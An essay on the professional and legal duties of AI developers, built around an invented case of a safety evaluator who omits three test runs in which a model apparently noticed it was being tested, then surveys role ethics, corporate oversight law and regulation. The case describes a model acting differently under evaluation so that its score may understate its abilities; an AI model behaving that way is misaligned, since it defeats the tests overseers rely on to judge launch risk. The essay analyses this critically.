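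In *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998), Arthur Applbaum argues that professionals don't change what an act is by renaming it. A lawyer who tries to make a court believe something she thinks is false will say that she is advocating rather than lying. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid "dishonesty", but they leave room for a lawyer to misstate in a negotiation what settlement her client would accept. Applbaum concludes, "So, though lawyers are not Liars®, they might still be liars". According to a summary of his book *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the general rule is that institutions and roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions".

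Staff at a frontier lab could redescribe a wrong in the same way. If the researcher in the invented case leaves her three odd runs in the log, she can truthfully say that she completed the evaluation protocol and that the model scored below the threshold. But she would still have known of a reason to doubt the score and kept it from the people deciding on the launch.

The AI case is mostly different from the lawyer's. Evaluators do need a few permissions, such as getting a model to attack software inside a sealed test. But the disputed duties would require developers to do more than the law or their employer requires, by testing harder, reporting more or releasing later. A role with such duties is easier to justify. A lawyer who deceives someone because of her role owes that person a justification, but nobody has a complaint against an unusually careful evaluator, except perhaps an employer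 who wants a faster release. The evaluator can still ask why she should carry the extra burden, and there are four main answers.

### What she undertook

The simplest answer is that she agreed to it.

1. People ought to do what they have undertaken to do, unless it is wrong in itself.
2. Anyone who takes a job as a safety evaluator undertakes to test models competently and to report what she finds.
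3. The researcher took such a job, so she ought to report the three runs.

The philosopher Michael Hardimon calls a similar idea the "standard view" of the roles people choose. On that view, as Simmons summarises it, people acquire the duties of a role by signing on for it. The argument distinguishes the researcher from the contractor who saw the same log while repairing the office network, because the contractor promised nothing about tests. Freedman refused to base professional morality on promises, since a promise to do evil binds weakly or not at all. That objection is serious in the case of a soldier ordered to kill civilians, but it doesn't apply to the researcher, because careful testing isn't evil.

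But the researcher made her promise to the lab, and someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If her manager tells her to forget the three runs, her promise no longer gives her a reason to mention them, even though criminals might use the model against a hospital.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers a way to extend the promise. Developers design AI assistants to seem attentive and concerned for the user's interests, and users come to rely on them. Lange argues that this amounts to an undertaking to act in the user's interest, and that the law of fiduciary duty typically recognises such undertakings even where the contract disclaims them. Some legal scholars reply that fiduciary duties are only the terms the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. Even if Lange is right, the argument doesn't quite fit the researcher,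 because the duty falls on whoever controls the assistant, usually a company, which owes it to users. The hospital's patients may never have used the model. A promise would cover them if evaluators as a group made one to the public, as Davis thinks engineers have done.

### Who relies on her

Reliance can create a duty even where nobody made an explicit promise.

1. If someone invites others to act on her work, knowing that they cannot check it, she owes them care in doing it.
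2. The researcher writes up test results for executives who cannot check them and who will use them to decide on the launch.
3. She therefore owes them care, which includes telling them about results that cast doubt on the score.

*A Normative Model of Professionalization* (Pouryousefi, 2013) explains professions roughly as a way to secure trust. A patient, for example, can't easily tell whether her doctor was diligent. Without grounds for trust, some patients would stay away, and both sides would lose. Professional associations respond with training requirements, codes, peer assessment and complaints procedures. The resulting duties make the exchange work for both parties, so they don't require exceptional virtue from doctors.

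People's reliance on someone doesn't create a duty if he did nothing to invite it. If people set their clocks by a neighbour's morning walk, he has no duty to keep taking it. The public has never heard of the researcher, and most people who trust the model trust the company or perhaps a regulator. But the executives rely on her and will read her report, and she knows that other people rely on them. If she gives the score and leaves out the three runs, the executives will assume that nothing odd happened. The contractor can stay silent without misleading anyone, because nobody expects a report from him.

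This is probably the best argument for treating the two differently. It doesn't by itself show that professional ethics is a separate domain, since misleading people who depend on you is wrong in any job.

### What she knows and can prevent

A third argument appeals to the danger itself.

1. Anyone who knows of a possible grave danger to others, and can help to avert it at modest cost, ought to do so.
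2. The researcher knows that the score may understate what the model can do, and she can report this at modest cost.
3. She therefore ought to report it.

Many experts seem to think that AI developers have an unusually large share of this responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 participants using the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments over several rounds. For nearly all of 24 risks, the median rating placed developers of general-purpose models between "highly" and "primarily" responsible. One participant reasoned that developers decide on a model's design and critical settings. However, participants rated governance actors as about equally responsible. The study also assessed developers as a group, so it is little evidence of what one employee owes.

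The argument also applies equally to the contractor, if he understands the log. In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau gives the example of a professor who helps her student to the exit during a library fire. She would have had to help a stranger too, so the duty does not come from her role, even if the role is the occasion for it. Worse, the argument covers only what a person knows. A researcher who never opened the log files would escape the duty, although reading them is part of her work.

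Power may explain more about a role's duties than knowledge does. Moreau also describes a commanding officer who alone knows a mission's full details and whose soldiers must obey her. The officer has to take more care of them than a stranger would, because the army has made them depend on her. She can't pass this duty on, even to someone better placed to keep them safe. If she decides that the war is unjust and stops fighting, she still has to lead her soldiers to safety and explain her decision to them.

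An evaluator commands nobody, but a lab gives her access to evidence that it keeps from almost everyone else, so outsiders depend on what she does with it. That would explain why she should look for problems as well as report them, and why she should tell her successor about the three runs if she resigned. The contractor's duty, by contrast, ends once he has warned someone who will look into the matter.

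### What she gets from the job

The last of the four arguments is about fairness.

1. People who accept the benefits of a position of trust owe the service for which others grant those benefits.
2. Frontier researchers accept high pay, standing and access to powerful technology because others trust them to handle it safely.
3. They therefore owe the public careful work.

This argument fits doctors well. The public lets them do things that nobody else may do and bars unlicensed competitors from treating patients. The public has given AI developers no comparable privileges. The lab pays them, so if they owe anything in return, they would seem to owe it to the lab, which might prefer that they stay silent. The argument also implies that a badly paid tester is allowed to be less careful than a well-paid one, which is hard to believe when both are checking the same model. The contractor gets an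 ordinary fee for an ordinary repair, so under this argument he has no further duty.

Benefit is therefore the weakest of these grounds at present. It would become stronger if legislators adopted a licence like the one Sharma proposes. Developers would then hold a valuable privilege from the public, so the licence would help create the duty it enforces.

### "Someone less careful would do it"

Suppose the researcher has a duty to report the runs. She may still feel that it makes no difference whether she does, since the lab could replace her. This replaceability defence has a more respectable version, which people can use to justify working on dangerous technology at all:

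1. Whether it is wrong to take part in something depends on what difference one's taking part makes.
2. If a careful person refuses the job, someone less careful will take it, and the results will be worse.
3. So it is not wrong for the careful person to take it.

Todd (2012) defends a position close to the first premise about career choice, arguing that the consequences of taking a job, after accounting for who would otherwise have done it, typically determine which option is ethically preferable. Todd considers the objection that there are side constraints, limits on what we may do even for the sake of a better result, but replies that the consequences are often large enough to outweigh them. Taliaferro (2017), a philosopher answering a reader's question, also grants that for a utilitarian it may be an open question who brings about a harm that nobody can prevent.

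The defence can justify taking the job only if the researcher then does it better than her replacement would. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 misleadingly low scores, she would report 60 and her likely replacement only 40. By staying in the job she adds 20 reports, but if she keeps quiet whenever her replacement would have, she adds none. The defence therefore can't also excuse her for leaving the three runs in the log.

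She might answer that she is staying silent to keep her post for a more serious case. If she demands a ten-day delay now, the lab may dismiss her, and her replacement will handle every later case. If she expects ten more cases as serious as this one, losing her post would mean two fewer reports, because she would have made six and her replacement would make four. Speaking up now gains one report, so silence does better only if the chance of dismissal is more than one in two. She may reasonably think it is that high at some companies. But the same reasoning is likely to lead her to stay silent in the next case too, and each time she follows it, her claim to be the more careful evaluator becomes less believable.

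Other replies hold that what a person does can matter even when it makes no difference to the outcome. A thief who takes a sleeping passenger's wallet can't excuse himself by saying that another thief in the carriage would have taken it. The researcher is still bound by her promise even if somebody else would have broken it. If replaceability excused one member of a large team, it could excuse all of them, since each could point to the others. In *AI's moral architects*, an interview published by Maastricht University, a researcher argues that companies benefit from treating developers as "replaceable cogs". Developers therefore have reason to be suspicious of the defence when their employer offers it.

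These replies don't show that careful people should refuse to work at frontier labs. If the work is permissible in itself, the prospect that someone careless would do it instead is a good reason to take the job. It is a much weaker reason to do a particular wrong that the lab asks for, such as signing a report that one knows will mislead its readers.

### Where ordinary morality runs out

Much of this supports the ordinary-morality view. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Most of what the four arguments rely on falls under his duties to keep promises, show gratitude, do good and prevent harm. Wu uses Ross's list to argue that even the lawyer's role remains connected to common moral principles. The evaluator's case is easier, because careful testing rarely requires her to set any of those duties aside. AI developers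 can therefore have demanding duties even if the separatist thesis is false. The ordinary-morality view is also right that the contractor ought to tell someone if he understands what he has seen.

This view has more trouble explaining exactly what the researcher must do. Ross offered no formula for weighing his duties against one another, and "prevent harm" does not settle whether three odd runs in sixty call for a new test. A defender can say that the researcher promised to be a competent evaluator. But someone still has to decide what competence requires, because neither her promise nor general morality specifies it in any detail.

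Moreau's discussion of taxes suggests how a role could supply the missing part. Everyone has a general duty to help others, which leaves open how much to give and to whom. When a state sets up a tax system, its citizens acquire a duty to pay a particular amount. Evaluators could create a similarly specific duty by agreeing, for example, to repeat any test in which the model's reasoning refers to being tested. A member who skipped the repeat would then breach a duty that the contractor never had. Her manager couldn't release her from it, because she would owe it to her colleagues and the public as well as to the lab.

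Defenders of the ordinary-morality view can call this a general duty made precise, and in a sense they would be right, but nobody could have worked out the precise version from general morality alone. Von Eschenbach, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, holds that anyone who enters a practice accepts the authority of its standards and lets others judge her work by them. He thinks that a profession's demands are often in tension with ordinary morality, but an agreement among evaluators to repeat suspect tests would not conflict with it. Defending such an agreement requires only a modest form of the distinct-domain view, on which professional standards add to general morality without overriding it.

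A role can create duties of its own only if it has standards and people who uphold them. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) draws on studies in which researchers asked AI developers about their moral agency. It finds that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but lack "a robust community to whom they can submit their choices for ethical scrutiny". A researcher can ask herself what a good evaluator would do, but she may know nobody outside her own lab who could tell her she got it wrong.

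## How duties divide between staff, executives and the company

Suppose the model goes on sale as planned, and two months later criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers and patients die. The researcher left three odd runs in a log file. Her manager passed on the score, and an engineer had written the testing software in a hurry. The executives trusted the score, and the board trusted the executives. Each of these people contributed only a little to the deaths.

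### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that when many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described three further barriers to accountability: developers treat errors as unavoidable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it (recounted in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

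Another philosopher, Philip Pettit, went further and described a problem of "no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. A hypothetical launch committee shows how this might happen. It launches only if the score is low enough, the test was sound and the safeguards work, and it decides each point by majority vote.

| | Score low enough? | Test sound? | Safeguards work? | Favours launching? |
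|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Executive B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Executive C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority on each point** | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Committee launches** |

Every executive thinks the launch is a mistake, but the committee launches anyway. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider conclusions like Pettit's "too quick". That seems right here, since any of the three executives could have asked for a vote on the launch itself. Braham and van Hees distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The hospital case looks like fragmentation. For example, the researcher is responsible for keeping quiet, and the executives are responsible for not asking how the team got its score.

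Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing a failure narrowly. When an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, perhaps nobody caused all the damage, but particular supervisors ignored warnings that a key safety device might fail. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. Executives need not foresee which subordinate will skip a procedure, but some faults are so common in organisations that any competent executive should expect them and take precautions.

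Thompson accepts that the harm may be far greater than the sum of everyone's fair share of blame. Blaming only the organisation doesn't help much, because then either all its members are equally guilty or all have an excuse. He proposes appointing particular people to oversee how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that everyone knows in advance who must answer for them. At a lab, one such person could be in charge of how doubts about a test get from the log files to the people who decide whether to launch.

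### When AI agents do much of the work

Labs have now handed much of this work to AI agents, and nobody can sensibly blame an AI agent. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures and claims come from the labs themselves, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26%.

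Suppose an AI agent wrote the testing software and an engineer approved the code along with 40 other changes that day. He is the person closest to any fault in it, and he shouldn't have approved code he didn't understand. But someone else decided that one person would review 41 changes in a day. Hurried review is the kind of common fault that Thompson thinks executives should expect. So as agents do more of the work, more of the responsibility for errors moves to the people who decide how much of that work gets checked.

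Those people may also find it harder to know what they are approving. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Since the company published that warning, its executives could hardly claim later that such a flaw surprised them.

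### What directors and executives owe in law

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so their directors owe duties of care and loyalty under Delaware law. Courts there rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Failing to find something out is not a decision, however, and a different test applies to it. The test takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case, and a court works through it roughly as follows:

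1. Did the directors make a good-faith effort to set up a system that would tell them about the company's central legal and compliance risks? If they utterly failed to, they may be liable.
2. If they had a system, did they consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a clear warning?
3. In either case, did they act in bad faith, knowing that they were not doing their duty?

Because of the third step, Delaware courts treat a failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty rather than of care, as Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill* explains. Even gross negligence is not enough to establish such a breach.

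*Marchand*, decided in 2019, followed the deaths of customers who had eaten contaminated ice cream from the company Blue Bell. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system at all for monitoring food safety. *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) quotes the court calling food safety "mission critical".

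Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show how much a reporting system protects a board. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed hundreds of people, a judge allowed a claim that the directors had both failed to set up a reporting system and ignored warnings to proceed, according to Skadden (2021). After the crashes, Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors and had managers report on safety at every board meeting. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another Boeing jet in mid-air, and stockholders sued again. The court dismissed their claims in August 2026. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that welcomed the decision, reports that the judge refused to treat the volume of safety reports as evidence of disloyalty and required any ignored warning to be "sufficiently similar" to the accident that followed.

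The directors in the invented case would probably win too. If their lab has a board committee on safety, as Anthropic does according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), they have a reporting system. They also can't have consciously ignored three runs that nobody told them about. An executive who received the researcher's report and suppressed it would be more likely to be held liable, because courts have extended the *Caremark* duty to corporate officers.

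The launch is also lawful, and it is unclear how far the doctrine covers lawful risks. A Delaware judge called cybersecurity mission critical for online service providers, but he didn't need to decide how far courts could review directors' handling of it, because the plaintiffs had not credibly alleged that the directors let the company break the law. The new laws on frontier AI could matter here because, where a statute requires a lab to keep to its safety framework, breaking the framework is unlawful. A board that never checks whether staff follow it then has a compliance problem of the kind *Caremark* covers. Even then, stockholders would be suing on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to the lab rather than to the hospital's patients.

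### What public-benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, companies that pursue profit and also commit to a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance this purpose against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, who would include the hospital's patients.

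The patients could not enforce the duty, though, because these provisions of the statute create no duty from directors to the beneficiaries. A director satisfies the balancing requirement with any informed and disinterested decision, unless it is "such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Every two years the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has served its purpose, but no independent auditor has to check the report.

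Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 therefore made the threshold much lower. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. At the opening price, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. A pension fund worried about reckless launches could now afford enough shares to sue, but it would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the launch.

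An investor who wants faster launches could sue as well, and the same deference would protect a cautious board. The main practical effect of public-benefit status is probably that directors can delay a model at stockholders' expense without much fear of losing in court. Anthropic's filing warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The law permits such caution but does not require it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) observes that public stockholders have no real voice in running the company, so they have to trust the seven founders to do the right thing.

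OpenAI's charter also has a stricter rule, which requires its directors to consider only the mission in safety decisions. On 28 September 2026 the company scrapped the release of its latest model over security concerns, according to CNA. The rule would require this, but an ordinary company might have done the same for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

### What managers owe beyond the law

Since the law leaves directors this much room, they need another way to decide whether to go ahead with a launch that is lawful but dangerous to outsiders. In an invented example, launching now rather than after ten more days of tests earns the lab an extra $40 million and is worth $20 million to its customers. But there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden ability that the tests would reveal and that criminals would use to do $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. The lab expects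 to pay only a tenth of that in compensation, because most victims could never prove where the attack came from. Launching now therefore gives the lab an expected gain of $30 million after compensation, but an expected loss of $40 million for society as a whole.

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives work for the company's owners and should normally make as much money for them as they can. He said an executive who spends the owners' money on a social cause is in effect taxing them without having been elected. On this view, the lab should launch. But Friedman also required managers to obey the law, follow "ethical custom" and avoid deception. If evaluators at every lab customarily repeated suspect tests, his rule would seem to require the delay. His argument about owners also has less force at a company whose stockholders bought their shares after reading that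 it might put humanity first.

In *Strategic Management* (1984), the management scholar R. Edward Freeman set out stakeholder theory, under which managers should consider everyone who can affect the company or is affected by it. The patients then count in their own right, but it is hard to know how much. Investors, staff and customers all benefit from an early launch, and the theory has no agreed way to weigh their gains against a small chance of disaster for strangers. An executive could sincerely consider everyone and still launch. Delaware's balancing requirement has the same weakness.

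The philosopher Joseph Heath argues in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually makes this benefit everyone. It does so only under certain conditions, such as prices reflecting the costs that companies impose on others and buyers knowing what they are buying. Regulators try to secure these conditions, but they lack information, and some rules would cost too much to enforce. Heath concludes that managers should not make money by exploiting the failures that regulators leave uncorrected.

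The invented launch clearly fails this test. It is profitable only because other people bear $90 million of the expected harm. If the lab had to pay for all the harm, launching now would lose $60 million, or $40 million even if it could charge customers for their whole benefit. Heath's view doesn't require the executives to be generous, so they can still charge what the market will bear and try to beat their rivals with a better model.

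Economists commonly worry that this kind of reasoning can backfire, because when a market falls short of the ideal in several ways, correcting one of them can make matters worse. If a careful lab delays and its customers move to a careless rival, the public may be in more danger than before. That is a good reason to check what rivals are actually doing, though an executive who wants to launch will be tempted to assume the worst of them. Heath also thinks companies should not oppose regulation that would correct a market failure. On that view, a lab that says competition prevents it from waiting has no excuse for lobbying against a rule that would make every lab wait.

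The duties Heath describes would disappear if regulators could close every gap in regulation, so his theory is compatible with the full-capture view in principle. In practice, it gives executives substantial duties that no statute contains. But those duties come from running a company in a competitive market, and the manager of a chemical plant has them too, so they don't show that AI developers have a professional ethics of their own.

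### Naming the responsible person

Britain has tried to address the problem of many hands in finance through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime, which has applied to some firms since 2016 and to others since 2019.

People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms keep a map that shows how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's assigned area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The firm must certify that staff in other jobs that could do serious harm, such as investment advisers, are fit for them. Conduct rules cover nearly everyone except support staff, and the first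 rule is to act with integrity.

The bank TSB's 2018 move of its customers to a new computer platform closely resembles an AI launch. The platform failed at once and left many customers unable to use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the bank's supplier was ready. Abarca hadn't written the faulty software, but he was responsible for checking whether it was safe to proceed.

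The British authorities reviewed the regime and published their first reforms in April 2026. According to Reed Smith (2026), the industry considered the regime broadly effective but found the approvals and certification unnecessarily burdensome. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) likewise describes a widespread wish to streamline the regime without undermining its benefits. Firms have reason to complain about rules that bind them, so their support for the basic design is some evidence in its favour. But their opinions can't show how much of the improvement in conduct came from naming individuals, because conduct in finance may have improved for other reasons.

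Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman proposed a similar approach for AI in the Law Gazette in late 2023. They noted that financial regulation covers people according to what they do rather than their job title or degree, which would suit an industry whose staff come from many backgrounds. They would regulate everyone who is paid to develop AI systems, so their proposal faces many of the same objections as licensing engineers. A narrower version could make one executive responsible for dangerous-capability tests, another for the work of AI agents, and the chief executive for the launch. This would largely remove the excuse of ignorance, because the executive in charge of testing, for example, would have to make sure that reports of odd runs reached her.

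The regime would be harder to run for AI than for banks. Bank supervisors have long experience of judging what counts as reasonable steps, whereas AI specialists still disagree about what to do when a model appears to detect that it is being tested. A frightened executive might also collect signatures and reports to protect herself, or discourage staff from putting doubts in writing. Naming her as responsible would achieve little if she could not stop a launch that the founders wanted, though a regulator who read the statements of responsibilities could at least see that her authority did not match her duties.

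The conduct rule on integrity would legally bind the researcher as well as the executives, but it is not obvious what it would require of her. In *Wingate v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, a 2018 case, England's Court of Appeal explained integrity as adherence to the ethical standards of one's own profession. Solicitors have developed such standards over generations, but evaluators have not yet agreed on the standards a tribunal would need to judge whether an evaluator showed integrity when she left three runs in a log.

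## What regulation can and cannot put into rules

A legislator could try to settle the researcher's case with a one-sentence rule requiring labs to report every run in which a model appears to notice that it is taking a test. The rule would help the researcher, but someone would soon have to decide whether it covers a model that writes "this looks like a textbook exercise". Lawyers and philosophers have given several reasons why better drafting can't remove all such questions. Defenders of the full-capture view can accept most of those reasons, because law consists of more than detailed rules.

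### Why written law leaves gaps

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words "open texture". Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in unforeseen cases. Whoever banned vehicles wanted a quiet park but never had to weigh quiet against a child's fun. Similarly, legislators who have never heard of AI models that can tell when they are being tested can't have decided how long to delay a launch while someone investigates. Hart still thought law could work, since most cases are clear and judges can settle the rest.

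Lon Fuller, who debated Hart about law and morality, drew a different limit in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He separated a morality of duty, the minimum that people must do for a society to work at all, from a morality of aspiration, which is about doing something as well as one can. Duty is like the rules of grammar, and aspiration is like a critic's advice on writing well. Courts can punish people who fall below the minimum, but they have no usable test of whether someone did her best. For an evaluator, keeping complete logs belongs to duty, while inventing a test that nobody has tried belongs to aspiration.

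Practices that begin as aspirations can become duties. This complicates the reply that defenders of the full-capture view can give Fuller, which is that regulation misses no duty by leaving out aspirations, since aspirations aren't duties. For example, letting a model attempt a task many times and keeping the best answer was once a clever idea, but by 2024 Anthropic counted its absence from some tests as a shortfall. Evaluators usually know before legislators do that competent testing has come to require such a practice.

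Christopher Stone, a law professor, made this problem of timing central to *Where the Law Ends* (1975), his book on controlling corporations. Lawmakers mostly respond to harm that has already happened, which a company's own chemists and engineers could often have foreseen. Lawmakers also depend on companies for much of what they know about a hazard. Frontier AI fits both points. California's law took effect more than two years after the first safety framework, and it relies heavily on practices the labs had developed.

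*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) gives the most systematic account of the limits of legal rules. It calls a law complete if the law specifies every potentially harmful action so clearly that nobody needs to interpret it. No general law meets that test, because it must apply to many people and unforeseen cases over a long period. It may have gaps or open-ended terms, and fast technological change makes both problems worse. A law written for one case could be more precise. American states used to pass separate bills to incorporate individual companies, until allegations of corruption mounted and many states adopted general incorporation laws. OpenAI's 20 concessions to the attorneys general resemble those separate bills, since they bind one company's directors fairly precisely but don't apply to other labs.

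Pistor and Xu ask who should hold what they call residual lawmaking power, the power to interpret a law and adapt it to new cases. They do not conclude that ethics must fill the gaps. Courts have to wait until someone brings a case, while regulators can investigate on their own initiative and stop an action before it does harm. Pistor and Xu favour regulators where the law is highly incomplete, the harm to outsiders could be large, and officials can standardise the actions they want to control. Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions. It only partly meets the third, because an agency can standardise how labs log and repeat tests much more easily than how an evaluator judges a strange result.

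The law's incompleteness is therefore as good an argument for an expert agency as for professional ethics. But Pistor and Xu assume that legislators, judges and regulators all try to serve the public, and they deliberately set aside the danger that an industry captures its regulator. That is a large assumption to make about AI, because so many of the experts work in the labs.

### Rules, standards and the number of cases

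Legislators can also choose how much to decide in advance. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two in *Rules Versus Standards* by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or leave that to whoever judges the act afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to find the right answer first, while a standard takes more work to use because people must find the answer again in each case.

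Suppose a rule on suspicious test runs takes 10 units of effort to write and 0.1 units each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 1 unit to write and 1 unit per case. For *n* cases, the rule takes 10 + 0.1*n* units and the standard takes 1 + *n*. The two totals are equal at ten cases.

| Cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 50 | 15 | 51 |

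The rule costs less than the standard only if it covers more than ten cases before it goes out of date. Traffic law easily meets that condition, but there are few frontier labs. If six labs each release four models a year, a rule that stays useful for two years covers 48 releases and costs much less than the standard. If new models make the rule useless after three months, it covers only six releases, and the standard costs less.

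These sums leave out the harm done by mistakes. A rule that labs must repeat every run in which the model mentions a test would cover runs where the mention was a harmless joke, and miss runs where the model recognised the test without mentioning it. Legislators could reduce such errors with a more complicated rule, and Kaplow treats how much detail to include as a separate choice from when to decide. But a more detailed rule takes longer to write and, in this field, may soon become incorrect.

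### When conscience works better than law

Legislators can also leave some conduct to morality. *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell, 2002) compares law and morality as systems of incentives. Law works mainly through the threat of sanctions, while morality works through guilt, the satisfaction of having acted well, and other people's disapproval and praise. Which one controls conduct better depends on the size and likelihood of the sanctions, the information each system needs and what each costs society to run.

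Guilt has one great advantage over a fine, which is that a person can't hide evidence from herself. Suppose the researcher gains 4 points by keeping quiet about the three runs, because she avoids an argument and protects her bonus. She would lose 100 points if she were fined, but officials have only a 2% chance of finding out, so her expected loss is 2. She would certainly lose 5 points to guilt, which is enough to stop her even though the fine alone isn't.

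Suppose an executive also knows about the runs, and launching on time is worth 50 points to him. He expects to lose only 7 points from the same guilt and the same fine, so he launches. To deter him, the state would have to raise the chance of discovery above 45% or impose a much larger fine. Morality alone works well where the temptation is small, so no law is needed to make people keep lunch appointments. Where the gain from wrongdoing and the possible harm are both large, society needs law as well.

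People at a frontier lab face both kinds of temptation. Officials cannot easily observe whether a researcher writes up an odd result, and doing so requires little sacrifice from her, so they can rely largely on her conscience. The executives' choice to launch is easier to observe, and far more money depends on it. Guilt may also be weaker among people who each contribute a little to a decision. The calculation assumes that the effects of guilt and the fine add up, which is wrong if the fine weakens the guilt, an effect known as motivational crowding out.

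### Can "reasonable care" cover everything?

The full-capture view is strongest when its defenders rely on a single broad standard instead of trying to list duties.

1. Whatever AI developers owe to other people as developers, a reasonable developer would do.
2. A statute can require developers to do what a reasonable developer would do, and can let courts and regulators penalise those who don't.
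3. So a statute can require everything that AI developers owe as developers.

A standard based on what a reasonable evaluator would do answers most objections to written rules. Legislators don't need to foresee models that can tell when they are being tested, because the standard applies as soon as such models appear. If the researcher should have reported the runs, a reasonable evaluator would have reported them, so the statute already covers her failure. A legislature could apply the standard to individual staff as well as to companies.

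Some might argue that the law should not enforce certain parts of morality, even if it could. Edmundson's *Are Law and Morality Distinct?* examines this as a question of "turf", asking whether there are valid moral requirements that legislators cannot validly turn into law. People who think there are usually have private life in mind, and that concern hardly applies to hiding evidence that a product could help criminals attack a hospital.

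The better reply is that a legal standard of reasonable care takes its content from professional practice. In medical malpractice cases, courts have traditionally asked what competent doctors do. Under the English test from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper. Doctors therefore largely decide what the law requires, although a judge applies it. On this argument, a statute requiring AI evaluators to take reasonable care would depend on a professional practice and could not replace it.

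Defenders of full capture can point out that courts treat an occupation's customs as evidence of what care requires, but sometimes reject them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for failing to give a woman in her early thirties a simple test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

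In both cases, however, an outsider could understand the missing precaution and see that it was cheap. The three odd runs are harder to judge. A judge would have to ask evaluators whether repeating the test would reveal anything, how a model's remarks relate to its behaviour, and whether ten days is a sensible delay. If evaluators had no settled practice, she would hear one expert from each side and choose between them, and the attack on the hospital would already have happened. An agency could improve on this by publishing guidance before anything went wrong, but it too would have to learn from people who run such tests.

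The broad standard therefore covers the researcher's duty without specifying what it is. The statute requires her to do what a careful evaluator would do about the runs, but she already knew that. Until a court or agency works out what that involves, evaluators will mostly have to do so themselves. This supports the modest form of the distinct-domain view, on which professional standards make general duties precise. It doesn't show that those standards must stay outside the law, since an agency could adopt them once they exist.

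### A fine worth eleven minutes

A statute may fail to enforce a duty if the penalty for breaking it is small. California's frontier AI law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its current revenue, projected over a full year, had passed $47 billion. At that rate, the maximum penalty for one violation equals about 11 minutes of revenue.

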